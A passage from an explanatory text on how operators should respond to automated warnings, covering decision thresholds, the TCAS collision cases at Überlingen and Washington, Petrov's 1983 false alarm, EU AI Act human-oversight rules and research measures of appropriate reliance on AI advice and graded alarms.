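Without a cross-check, true and false warnings look alike to the operator, so answering some and ignoring others gains nothing. This is why probability matching, or answering the same share of warnings as are true, does poorly. The operator should answer every warning if the PPV (the share of warnings that are true) is above C/(C + L), and none if it is below, where C is the loss from a needless response and L is the loss that a needed response prevents. Nothing about an individual warning can improve this decision, so it can be made before any warning appears by whoever best knows the PPV and these losses, who is seldom the person on duty.

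A policy fixed in advance can also include responses between obeying a warning and ignoring it. Operators can take a small, reversible step, such as pausing a computer command, while they wait for evidence. They can also choose to act only if a second source agrees.

In the earlier example, about 9.5 of 509 warnings were true, a needless response wasted 20 minutes, and an unanswered true warning did harm equivalent to 1,980 minutes. Suppose an ordinary check would finish too late to prevent any of that harm, but a holding step would prevent 90% of it. The holding step and a later check take three minutes together. Suppose also that a second tool responds at once, has the same hit rate (95%) and false alarm rate (5%) as the first, and makes errors independently of it.

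| Policy for all 509 warnings | Calculation | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 9.5 × 1,980 | 18,810 |
| Obey | 499.5 × 20 | 9,990 |
| Take a holding step, then check | 509 × 3 + 9.5 × 198 | 3,408 |
| Act only if the second tool agrees | 24.975 × 20 + 0.475 × 1,980 | 1,440 |

The last policy performs best here only because the second tool is so good. If that tool's hit rate were 50%, the time lost would rise to about 9,900 minutes, nearly as much as from obeying every warning. If it always repeated the first tool's errors, it would confirm all 509 warnings and save no time.

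Obeying a warning by rule is best when a needless response would do little harm compared with the danger, no further evidence will arrive in time, and no smaller step would help. A holding step, such as pausing a command, is best when it prevents most of the harm and the operator can undo it. Someone must also follow it up, because a paused command is effectively cancelled if nobody reviews it.

Holding back is best when a needless response would do irreversible harm. If responding to a false warning is ten times as bad as failing to respond to a true one, a response is justified only when the danger is at least 91% likely. In the example, one warning makes the danger 1.9% likely, and two independent warnings make it 27% likely. Three raise the probability to 87%, which is still too low, and a fourth raises it to 99%.

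### Collision avoidance by rule

The rule for pilots is to obey the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a warning tool carried on airliners. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with information such as their altitude. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the two kinds of warning that the current version gives. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") alerts the pilots to an aircraft that may become a threat. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control their vertical speed, but never to turn.

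When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their advisories by radio. The first unit to select a direction transmits it, and the other must select the opposite one. If both select the same direction at once, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection.

This coordination is another reason to obey, besides the lack of time. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. If each moves 300 feet as advised, they pass 600 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, they pass 300 feet apart. If one crew moves 300 feet the wrong way, they are at the same height again, and the crew that obeyed has helped cause the collision. Each crew's safety therefore depends on what the other does, and they have no time to consult each other.

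A pilot who obeys a false collision advisory usually moves the aircraft only a few hundred feet before returning to its assigned height, whereas ignoring a true one can kill everyone on both aircraft. Obeying therefore makes sense even if most advisories are unnecessary.

### Überlingen

The rule was less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the final minute. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet under one controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations while his colleague rested.

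| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend |
| 34 | | Pilot begins to follow the advisory |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | Advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent by radio |
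| 8 | Advisory to climb faster | |

The advisory to climb came in the same second that the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and mentioned traffic at 36,000 feet, which seemed to confirm that they should descend.

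The controller did not know about the TCAS advisories. He had decided on his instruction before they appeared, and he did not hear the Boeing crew report that they were descending. Although his instruction looked like a second source contradicting TCAS, he had not judged the advisory to be wrong.

The Tupolev's crew also saw the Boeing, but this did not give them a reliable way to check the advisory. The commander had spotted it about 10 nautical miles away, and the navigator said it would pass beneath them. The controller had told them to look to the right, but the Boeing was on the left. The investigators concluded that pilots must follow a resolution advisory because they have "no better basis for a decision".

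But the crew's instructions had not made that clear. The aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, yet it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions and left the final decision to the commander. The pilots had taken a TCAS course but had not practised in a simulator. The investigators listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes, along with the crew's descent, the controller's late instruction and the staffing in Zurich.

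Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had almost collided in Japan in nearly identical circumstances, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012). Albright adds that American rules already gave TCAS priority over a controller's instructions, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, did not address what pilots should do when the two conflicted.

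Under rules ICAO settled in 2003, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation adds that by not responding, a crew effectively takes on responsibility itself.

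Engineers also changed the system. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), version 7.1 replaced the confusing advisory "adjust vertical speed", which had led some pilots to move the wrong way, with "level off". It also improved how the system handles encounters that get worse after the first advisory, such as when both aircraft move in the same direction.

### How often pilots obey

Even with a clear rule, many pilots do not follow advisories as instructed. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied a year of radar records from the busiest European airspace for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. The records covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,256 initial resolution advisories, or about one per 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one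 roughly every ten years.

In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, Drozdowski and Michalski analysed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They report that pilots followed only 38% of them and ignored or flew opposite to 58%. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly.

The 38% figure probably overstates how often pilots disobeyed. ICAO expects pilots to react within five seconds. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who did everything right could narrowly fail a check made at eight seconds. Radar also updated each aircraft's position only every four seconds. The researchers also used a method that allowed for reaction time and acceleration, but still found that many pilots had not responded correctly. *Assessment of Pilot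 Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of this work, notes that recordings from the aircraft might show which method is better.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots disobeyed. Perhaps it is partly because many advisories seem unnecessary. According to the NTSB, the system can give an advisory when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast but its crew intends to level off 1,000 feet from another aircraft, or when pilots have agreed to stay clear of each other by sight. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, note that some aviation organisations wanted fewer such advisories. Pilots who can see the other aircraft may also believe they have verified that the advisory is false. Some may be right, but Überlingen shows that people can badly misjudge another aircraft's path at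 night.

Following advisories correctly made encounters safer. Michalski and Drozdowski found that the vertical distance between aircraft increased when pilots did so and decreased when they did not. Airline pilots generally complied better than crews of cargo, military and business aircraft, but the type of aircraft made no significant difference.

A designer who assumes perfect obedience will therefore overestimate how much safety a rule provides. If each crew independently has a two-thirds chance of responding correctly, both will do so in only 44% of encounters in which both get an advisory. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) makes a similar criticism of simulations that treat pilots as equally likely to respond in every encounter. These simulations can underestimate the risk of collision when pilots are less likely to respond.

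### The Washington collision

A rule that pilots must obey a system's instructions cannot help when the system is designed not to give them. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet had the collision-avoidance system TCAS, but during a descent TCAS does not give resolution advisories, which tell pilots how to avoid a collision, below 900 feet above the ground. The helicopter had no TCAS and was not required to have it.

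Designers chose that limit because aircraft waiting on the ground to depart had been triggering needless advisories for arriving crews. According to the NTSB, newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which provides another way to remove many of these false warnings, but nobody adjusted the limit.

About 20 seconds before the collision, with the jet at 448 feet, its crew received only a traffic advisory. The spoken warning did not include a direction, so they would have had to look at a display and then search outside. The cockpit recording contains no reply to the advisory and no discussion of looking for traffic, and we don't know whether they looked.

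The absence of an instruction to climb was therefore not evidence that climbing was unnecessary. When designers limit a warning tool in certain conditions, operators need to know that they can't treat its silence in those conditions as a sign of safety. The limit may still have been justified, because an instruction to descend close to the ground could cause a crash, and frequent needless climbs would disrupt landings. The NTSB recommended that the US Federal Aviation Administration study lower limits for ACAS X, the planned replacement for TCAS, and require them if they prove safe. The NTSB cites agency studies finding that the airliner version of ACAS X, which no airline was using yet, improves safety by 20% and gives 65% fewer alerts than TCAS.

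Starting 26 seconds before the collision, a conflict alert also warned the controller with a sound and flashing letters beside both aircraft on the radar display. The software uses three methods to detect possible conflicts but shows the same alert for all of them, so the controller has to work out how serious each one is. Controllers at the airport told investigators that these alerts were common and often concerned aircraft that were not in conflict, such as ones flying apart. Radar recordings showed five alerts in the 18 minutes before the collision.

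Six seconds after the alert began, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. Three seconds later, he told them to pass behind it, but a brief press of the helicopter's transmit button blocked part of the message. The crew replied that they had an aircraft in sight and asked permission to keep clear of it visually. The controller agreed.

This was an attempt to verify the warning, but the crew's answer was weak evidence. When they first reported seeing the jet, about two minutes before the collision, it was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark from the south. A crew watching the wrong one would still have said yes. By the second exchange, the aircraft were less than a nautical mile apart. An immediate instruction to turn would have been better than a question, because it would have done little harm even if the crew had been watching the right aircraft.

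The accident had more important causes than failed warnings. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the federal agency for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on evidence of the danger. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

### Petrov's decision

People often cite Stanislav Petrov's story as a reason never to obey a machine by rule. On 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The computers reported one launch and then four more, with high confidence. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the warnings to sunlight reflected off high clouds.

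Stanislav Petrov had little way to check the warning. Ground radar might have confirmed an attack, but only once the missiles had risen above the horizon, several minutes after a satellite could detect their launch. He judged the warning by the number of missiles it reported. He told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and he had learned to expect a massive attack. He also distrusted the new system.

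It was reasonable to infer a malfunction from only five apparent launches. Suppose a malfunction would produce five or fewer half the time, but a real attack would begin that way only once in 100 times. Seeing just five would then reduce the odds of a real attack, relative to a malfunction, by a factor of 50. But the count came from the same satellite system that gave the warning, and its value as evidence depended on an assumption about American plans. A small strike on Soviet leaders, or the first few missiles of a large attack, would have looked the same.

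Accounts differ on what else influenced him. Hoffman's article also cites the lack of radar confirmation. In a 2013 BBC interview, Petrov emphasised how unsure he had been and said he knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. He also recalled that other operators had seen no missiles, but that his instructions put the computer's reading first.

People also disagree about how close the world came to war. Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing it. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source. If so, Soviet policy already required confirmation from other sources, and Petrov's judgment was one safeguard among several. But frightened leaders with only minutes to decide might not have followed written procedures.

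A good outcome in one case cannot show that operators should trust their instincts over a warning. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right that night. To judge the rule of trusting instinct, we have to count the real dangers it would miss as well as the false alarms it would stop, and no real nuclear attack has tested it.

The better argument for Petrov's decision is based on how much harm each mistake would have done. A needless nuclear response could have killed millions of people, and responding to a real attack would not have stopped missiles already in flight. C was therefore enormous, while L was small or at least doubtful, so only very strong evidence could have justified a response. The harms are reversed for a pilot who receives a resolution advisory, so by the same reasoning the pilot should obey it.

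### The demand that a human decide

Laws and policies often require that a person make the final decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
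- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. However, two people who compare the same blurry photographs may make the same mistake.

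These duties do not apply yet. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

A provider can supply override and stop buttons and explain what a warning means, but it cannot give an operator evidence that does not exist yet. When an operator cannot verify a warning, a company might therefore meet most of the formal requirements even though the operator has no way of knowing when to use the override.

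Ben Green made this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. He argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight anyway makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the system's operators. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

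A hospital could easily leave each nurse to decide how to respond to alerts that are right 2% of the time and that she cannot check. If she ignores one and the patient dies, the records will show that she had a warning. If she responds to all of them, she may neglect other patients. To choose well, she would need to know how often the alerts are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the hospital has told her neither.

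A defender of human control could reply that people can know when to stop a system without fully understanding it. A passenger can pull an emergency brake without knowing how the train works. A person may notice that a tool is producing absurd warnings, that someone is using it for a purpose it wasn't designed to serve, or that harm is already occurring. Nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to switch off its sepsis alerts, and the nurses did not have to judge every alert first.

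This reply is convincing when stopping is safe and the person has some evidence that something is wrong. It is much weaker when inaction is dangerous. A pilot can set TCAS to give only traffic advisories, but this removes the instructions that might prevent a collision. If failures are rare, someone who stops a system at random will also interrupt it more often when it is working than when it is failing.

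The power to stop a system also does not answer Green's point about blame. It is fair to hold operators who cannot verify individual warnings responsible for following a clear and workable policy and for reporting signs that it is failing. The people who chose the policy and could measure its results are responsible for the policy itself. The German investigators reasoned similarly when they named both the contradictory rules and the crew's decision to descend as causes of the Überlingen collision.

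## Calibrated reliance

Any policy for answering warnings depends on someone's estimate of how accurate the tool is. Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool as much as its accuracy warrants, both when it warns and when it is silent. The idea owes much to *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust by Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People who trust a machine beyond its abilities tend to misuse it, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. People who trust a machine too little tend not to use it, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

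Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can fit a machine. Calibration is how closely someone's trust in the machine matches its capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust varies across the machine's functions and across situations.

Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose a nurse receives three types of alert that are right 10%, 40% and 90% of the time, and she guesses 45%, 47% and 48%. Her average guess is correct, but she will treat an alert that is usually false much like one that is almost always true.

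The Washington collision shows why specificity matters. A pilot with specific trust relies on TCAS for instructions to climb or descend at 10,000 feet, but not in the last moments of a landing, when the system no longer gives them. Trust also lacks specificity when false alarms make people doubt a tool's silence. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, found this effect in people's behaviour but no significant sign of it in their own estimates. People may therefore judge a tool correctly but not act on that judgement.

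### Trust, agreement and being right

Researchers sometimes measure reliance by asking people how much they trust a tool. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared people's answers with their behaviour. Those who reported more trust followed the model's verdicts more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so reported trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Lee and See cite a more surprising result from 1993. When an automated system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire noticed more of its failures than people who scored low (53% versus 19%).

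Counting how often people agree with a tool measures behaviour directly but can mislead. Suppose two operators each receive 100 warnings, of which 80 are true. One accepts 80 at random, and the other accepts exactly the 80 true ones. The table adds a third operator who accepts every warning.

| Operator | Warnings accepted | True warnings accepted | False warnings rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
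| Random | 80 | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68% |
| Discerning | 80 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Obedient | 100 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |

The random and discerning operators have the same agreement rate, and all three operators may trust the tool equally. The random operator is matching probabilities, and would do better to accept every warning if accepting a false warning is as bad as rejecting a true one. An operator who believes that 80% of warnings are true is well calibrated, but that does not mean they should accept 80% of them.

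Being right is what matters in the end, but it is harsh to judge a single decision only by whether it was right. An operator who cannot check a warning, and accepts it because such warnings are usually true, has decided sensibly even if this one turns out to be false. A good measure of reliance should distinguish such bad luck from poor judgement.

### Measuring changes of mind

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure whether people change their minds when they should. Each person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. The researchers ignore cases in which the advice agrees with the first decision, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. They calculate two rates from the rest:

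relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions kept after wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

If the three operators in the table had judged all 100 cases harmless before the warnings appeared, the random operator would have a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 20%. The discerning operator would score 100% on both, and the obedient operator would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%.

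The two rates are most informative together. Subtracting RSR from 100% gives the share of wrong advice that led people to abandon a right decision. If that share equals RAIR, as it does for the random operator, people change their minds as readily for wrong advice as for right advice.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it.

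| Group | Changed to the right answer after right advice (RAIR) | Changed to the wrong answer after wrong advice (100% − RSR) | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30% | 28% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 39% | 31% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The first group changed their minds almost equally often after right and wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. The researchers nevertheless took the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, and its low RAIR as a sign that they relied on the AI too little. But people had little reason to defer to an AI that was right half the time, since they were right slightly more often. With the highlighted words, people changed their minds about 8 percentage points more often after right advice than after wrong advice, although the rise in RAIR was only just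 statistically significant.

We can partly work out the same rates for the German safety net, which interrupts only when a radiologist has called an examination unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 alerts, of which 873 did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, and rejected 1,156. If none of the rejected alerts concerned a real cancer, RAIR is 100% and RSR is 57%. If 51 did, RAIR falls to 80% and RSR only to 56%. We therefore already know roughly how often radiologists resist false alerts, but it will take years of follow-up to learn how often they accept true ones.

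A score that combines following correct advice with overriding wrong advice can rise even when people get no better at telling the two kinds of advice apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). This can easily happen with a tool that is usually right. If 80% of its advice is correct and people follow an extra 5% of all its advice, whether or not it is right, the share of appropriate responses rises by 3 points.

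### Separating two kinds of loss

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that defining reliance by the outcome of each case can lead to contradictions. Suppose people who use an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. They appear to rely on it too little, yet researchers who count the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much under the usual definition.

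Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. It uses five quantities:

- The reliance level, γ, is the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree.
- The baseline, R₀, is the average payoff from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better.
- The benchmark, R, is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and each time picks the one more likely to pay off.
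- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best average payoff for an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the person did.
- B is the person's actual average payoff.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two answers well, and Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for both losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

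Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The table shows both losses for the three operators, with one point for each right decision in 100 warnings. The losses are in points because the formulas would divide by zero in the second row.

| Operator | Can the evidence separate true from false warnings? | R | Rᵐ | B | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
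|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 100 | 100 | 68 | 0 | 32 |
| Random | No | 80 | 68 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Obedient | Yes | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Discerning | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The random operator behaves the same way in the first two rows but needs a different remedy in each. The operator should learn to read the evidence where it exists, and otherwise accept every warning.

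The method explains the obedient operator's result less well. It attributes the whole loss to excessive reliance, but an operator may accept every warning because they cannot read the evidence. Persuading this operator to reject 20 warnings, without teaching them which ones to reject, would lower their score from 80 to about 68.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school admission questions. People followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people often cannot tell correct from wrong recommendations. Adjusting their overall level of trust would not solve that problem.

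The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain, though. When almost every case is unique, nobody can observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. The main estimate therefore gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which makes real people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate, based on groups of similar cases, supported their conclusions.

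This method is useful for warning tools partly because its payoff can weight errors differently. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless response, researchers can score it that way. RAIR and RSR do not account for the harm done by either error.

### What a warning tool leaves unrecorded

Both methods require knowing what the operator would have decided without the tool's advice. A sepsis alert usually arrives before the clinician has recorded a judgment, so nobody knows whether the clinician would have noticed the sepsis anyway. Most tools also leave no record of dangers that both the tool and the operator missed.

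Even the safety net recovers the missing decision only approximately, because radiologists may read less carefully when they know it is switched on.

Shadow mode, described earlier, shows what operators do without the tool's warnings. After launch, the organisation can use randomised withholding, in which the tool suppresses a small random share of its warnings. Chance alone decides which warnings operators see, so any systematic difference in how they handle the two sets of cases is due to the warnings. Suppose an organisation looks at dangers that were serious enough to pass the warning threshold and gets these results:

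| Condition | Dangers that operators found, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Shadow mode before launch | 60 |
| After launch, warning withheld | 50 |
| After launch, warning shown | 80 |

Every 100 true warnings helped operators find 30 more dangers, but the tool's net gain was only 20, perhaps because operators had begun to leave the checking to it. Other changes since the launch may also explain the difference. To rule them out, the organisation could randomly assign some operators to shadow mode, where the tool runs but its warnings are hidden, and compare them with operators who see the warnings.

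Withholding warnings requires many cases when most warnings are false. With the PPV of 1.9% from the earlier example, each group would need about 5,400 warnings to include 100 real dangers. Withholding also makes the tool's silence less reliable. If a tool with a 95% hit rate suppresses one warning in ten, its effective hit rate falls to 85.5%, so it misses almost three times as many dangers. Operators should know this, but knowing it may lead them to check silent cases more carefully than usual.

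Withholding a collision warning from a pilot would be hard to defend. Withholding a warning is easier to justify when its benefit is doubtful and the danger develops slowly enough for someone else to intervene. A designer could also lower the warning threshold slightly and show a random half of the additional warnings. This would test the value of those warnings without removing any existing protection.

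Audits of silence look for dangers among cases that produced no warning. In a million cases like those in the earlier example, the tool would stay silent in about 949,000 and miss 50 dangers. Suppose 30 of the missed dangers are among the 20,000 silent cases with the highest scores. Auditors who examined a random 4,000 of those 20,000 would expect to find 6, and multiplying by five would give the correct total of 30.

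The remaining 929,000 cases are much harder to audit. An audit of 4,000 of them would have only about an 8% chance of finding any of the other 20 dangers. If the auditors found none, they could say with 95% confidence only that the remaining cases contained fewer than about 700 dangers. An organisation therefore also has to track later outcomes, such as cancers diagnosed between screening appointments.

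Auditors should judge each case without knowing that the tool was silent, since that knowledge could bias them. They should also record whether the operator found the danger, because catching a danger that the tool missed is evidence that the operator was still checking.

### Telling operators how accurate the tool is

The simplest way to improve calibration is to state the tool's accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged hotel reviews with several kinds of AI help. People did best when they saw the AI's answer with a statement of the AI's accuracy. Their reliance loss was similar to that of people who saw the answer with a heatmap of influential words, but their discrimination loss was smaller. This is a little surprising, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review and cannot directly show which answers are wrong. The figure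 may have helped people weigh the AI's answer against their own doubts.

Even so, every group would have scored higher by always following the AI. In the Berlin experiments, too, some students who knew the exact PPV still responded to only some of the warnings they could not check. Telling people how accurate a tool is improves their beliefs about it, but they may also need to be told how to respond given that accuracy.

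A tool that interrupts after a decision needs an accuracy figure for the warnings that operators see. At least 9% of the German safety net's alerts concerned women with cancer. The proportion was probably higher among all examinations that exceeded the software's threshold, because radiologists had already noticed the more obvious cancers and so received no alert for them. A figure based on every examination above the threshold would make the alerts seem more reliable than they are.

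### Graded warnings

Likelihood alarms use colour or wording to show how likely a warning is to be true, such as red for "too high" and yellow for "potentially too high". In an experiment reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), participants with an ordinary on-off alarm answered about 70% of its warnings, which were true 43% of the time. Participants with likelihood alarms answered 99% of red warnings, which were true 88% of the time, and 31% of yellow warnings, which were true 29% of the time.

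Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), then tested whether more grades would help. They randomly assigned 44 students to one of three alarms in a simulated chemical plant. All three alarms detected faults equally well and gave 68 warnings per 100 containers. The students practised with feedback, and the researchers then told them the true PPVs. The students could not check the warnings and lost two points for each wrong decision.

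| Alarm | Warning | Number | PPV | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The response rates imply that students made about 18 wrong decisions with three grades of warning, 22 with two and 35 with the on-off alarm. An ideal student would have made about 17, 17 and 29. The third grade would not have helped an ideal student, because an amber warning that is right half the time gives no reason to prefer either response. It helped real students because they almost stopped answering the yellow warnings.

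Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may have reduced the three grades to two responses, acting on red and amber and treating yellow like a green light. If so, an on-off alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of misses did not fall significantly. Graded warnings could therefore be dangerous where misses are much worse than false alarms. With two grades, about 15 of the 29 faults that the alarm detected produced only a yellow warning. If a miss were ten times as bad as a needless repair, students should have responded to every warning that had more than a 9% chance of being true, including all the yellow ones. But marking a warning yellow seems to make people more likely to ignore it.

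Graded warnings have not helped in every experiment. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for three levels over two in their cockpit traffic display, and the Berlin group found none when checking a warning took more effort. In Wiczorek and Manzey's study, participants performed best when they had both graded warnings and a way to check them.

Grading warnings by probability suits a tool that interrupts after a decision because the interruption can vary in strength with the grade. For example, a prescribing program could block an order that is very likely to cause harm and put a less certain concern in a list for the doctor to read before the end of the visit. The designer should base the required response to each grade on the harm from each kind of error as well as on the probability, and the operator should know what that response is.

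### Feedback on outcomes

Operators can also learn a tool's accuracy by finding out what happened after each warning, but this takes a long time when danger is rare. With a PPV of 1.9%, about 15% of operators would see no true warning among their first 100 and could reasonably conclude that the tool was useless. A hospital that pools the results from all its staff can estimate the tool's accuracy much better than any clinician could alone.

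Feedback can also be one-sided. A doctor who acts on a warning soon finds out whether the patient was ill, but one who dismisses it may never hear what happened, especially if the patient goes elsewhere. The organisation should therefore follow up dismissed warnings and cases where the tool gave no warning, as well as accepted warnings. It should also tell operators whether a decision was reasonable given what they knew, so that they do not abandon a good policy after one unlucky result.

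The experiments on likelihood alarms cannot show how much feedback helps, because the students in every group received it during practice. Lee and See report that when a machine's capability changes, some people's trust changes a lot and other people's changes little, so the same feedback may affect people differently.

### Deciding before seeing advice

People who see advice before deciding may settle on an answer close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Making them decide first should protect their independent judgement. The simulation in *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) assumes that advice pulls a person's judgement towards it only if they see it before deciding, but does not test this.

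An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, tested whether people do better if they decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Participants estimated how likely defendants were to be arrested again. One group saw the recommendation along with each case, and the other made an estimate first and could then revise it. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy, false alarms or misses. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, everyone decided first, and people who then saw only the AI's answer became slightly less accurate than they had been on their own. Deciding first gives people their own answer to compare with the AI's, but they still have to choose well between the two.

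Requiring operators to decide before they see an AI tool's advice takes time, because they have to work through every case before getting any help. A tool that warns only after a decision doesn't add this work, since the operator was going to decide anyway. Its designer should have it record the decision before the warning appears, and show the warning while the operator can still easily change course.

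Operators may put less effort into their first decision once they know a tool will check it. An organisation can look for this by comparing first decisions made after launch with those made in shadow mode, when the tool runs but operators don't see its warnings. If operators miss more dangers in their first decisions after launch, the tool is replacing part of their judgement as well as checking it.

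## Trials of warning tools in medical care

AI Consult, the program that checks clinicians' records in Nairobi, has been tested more thoroughly than most warning tools. Two studies in the same network of clinics compared clinicians who could see its alerts with colleagues who could not. The first relied mainly on physicians' ratings of the clinicians' notes, while the second also followed patients for two weeks to see whether their treatment failed.

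### How AI Consult works

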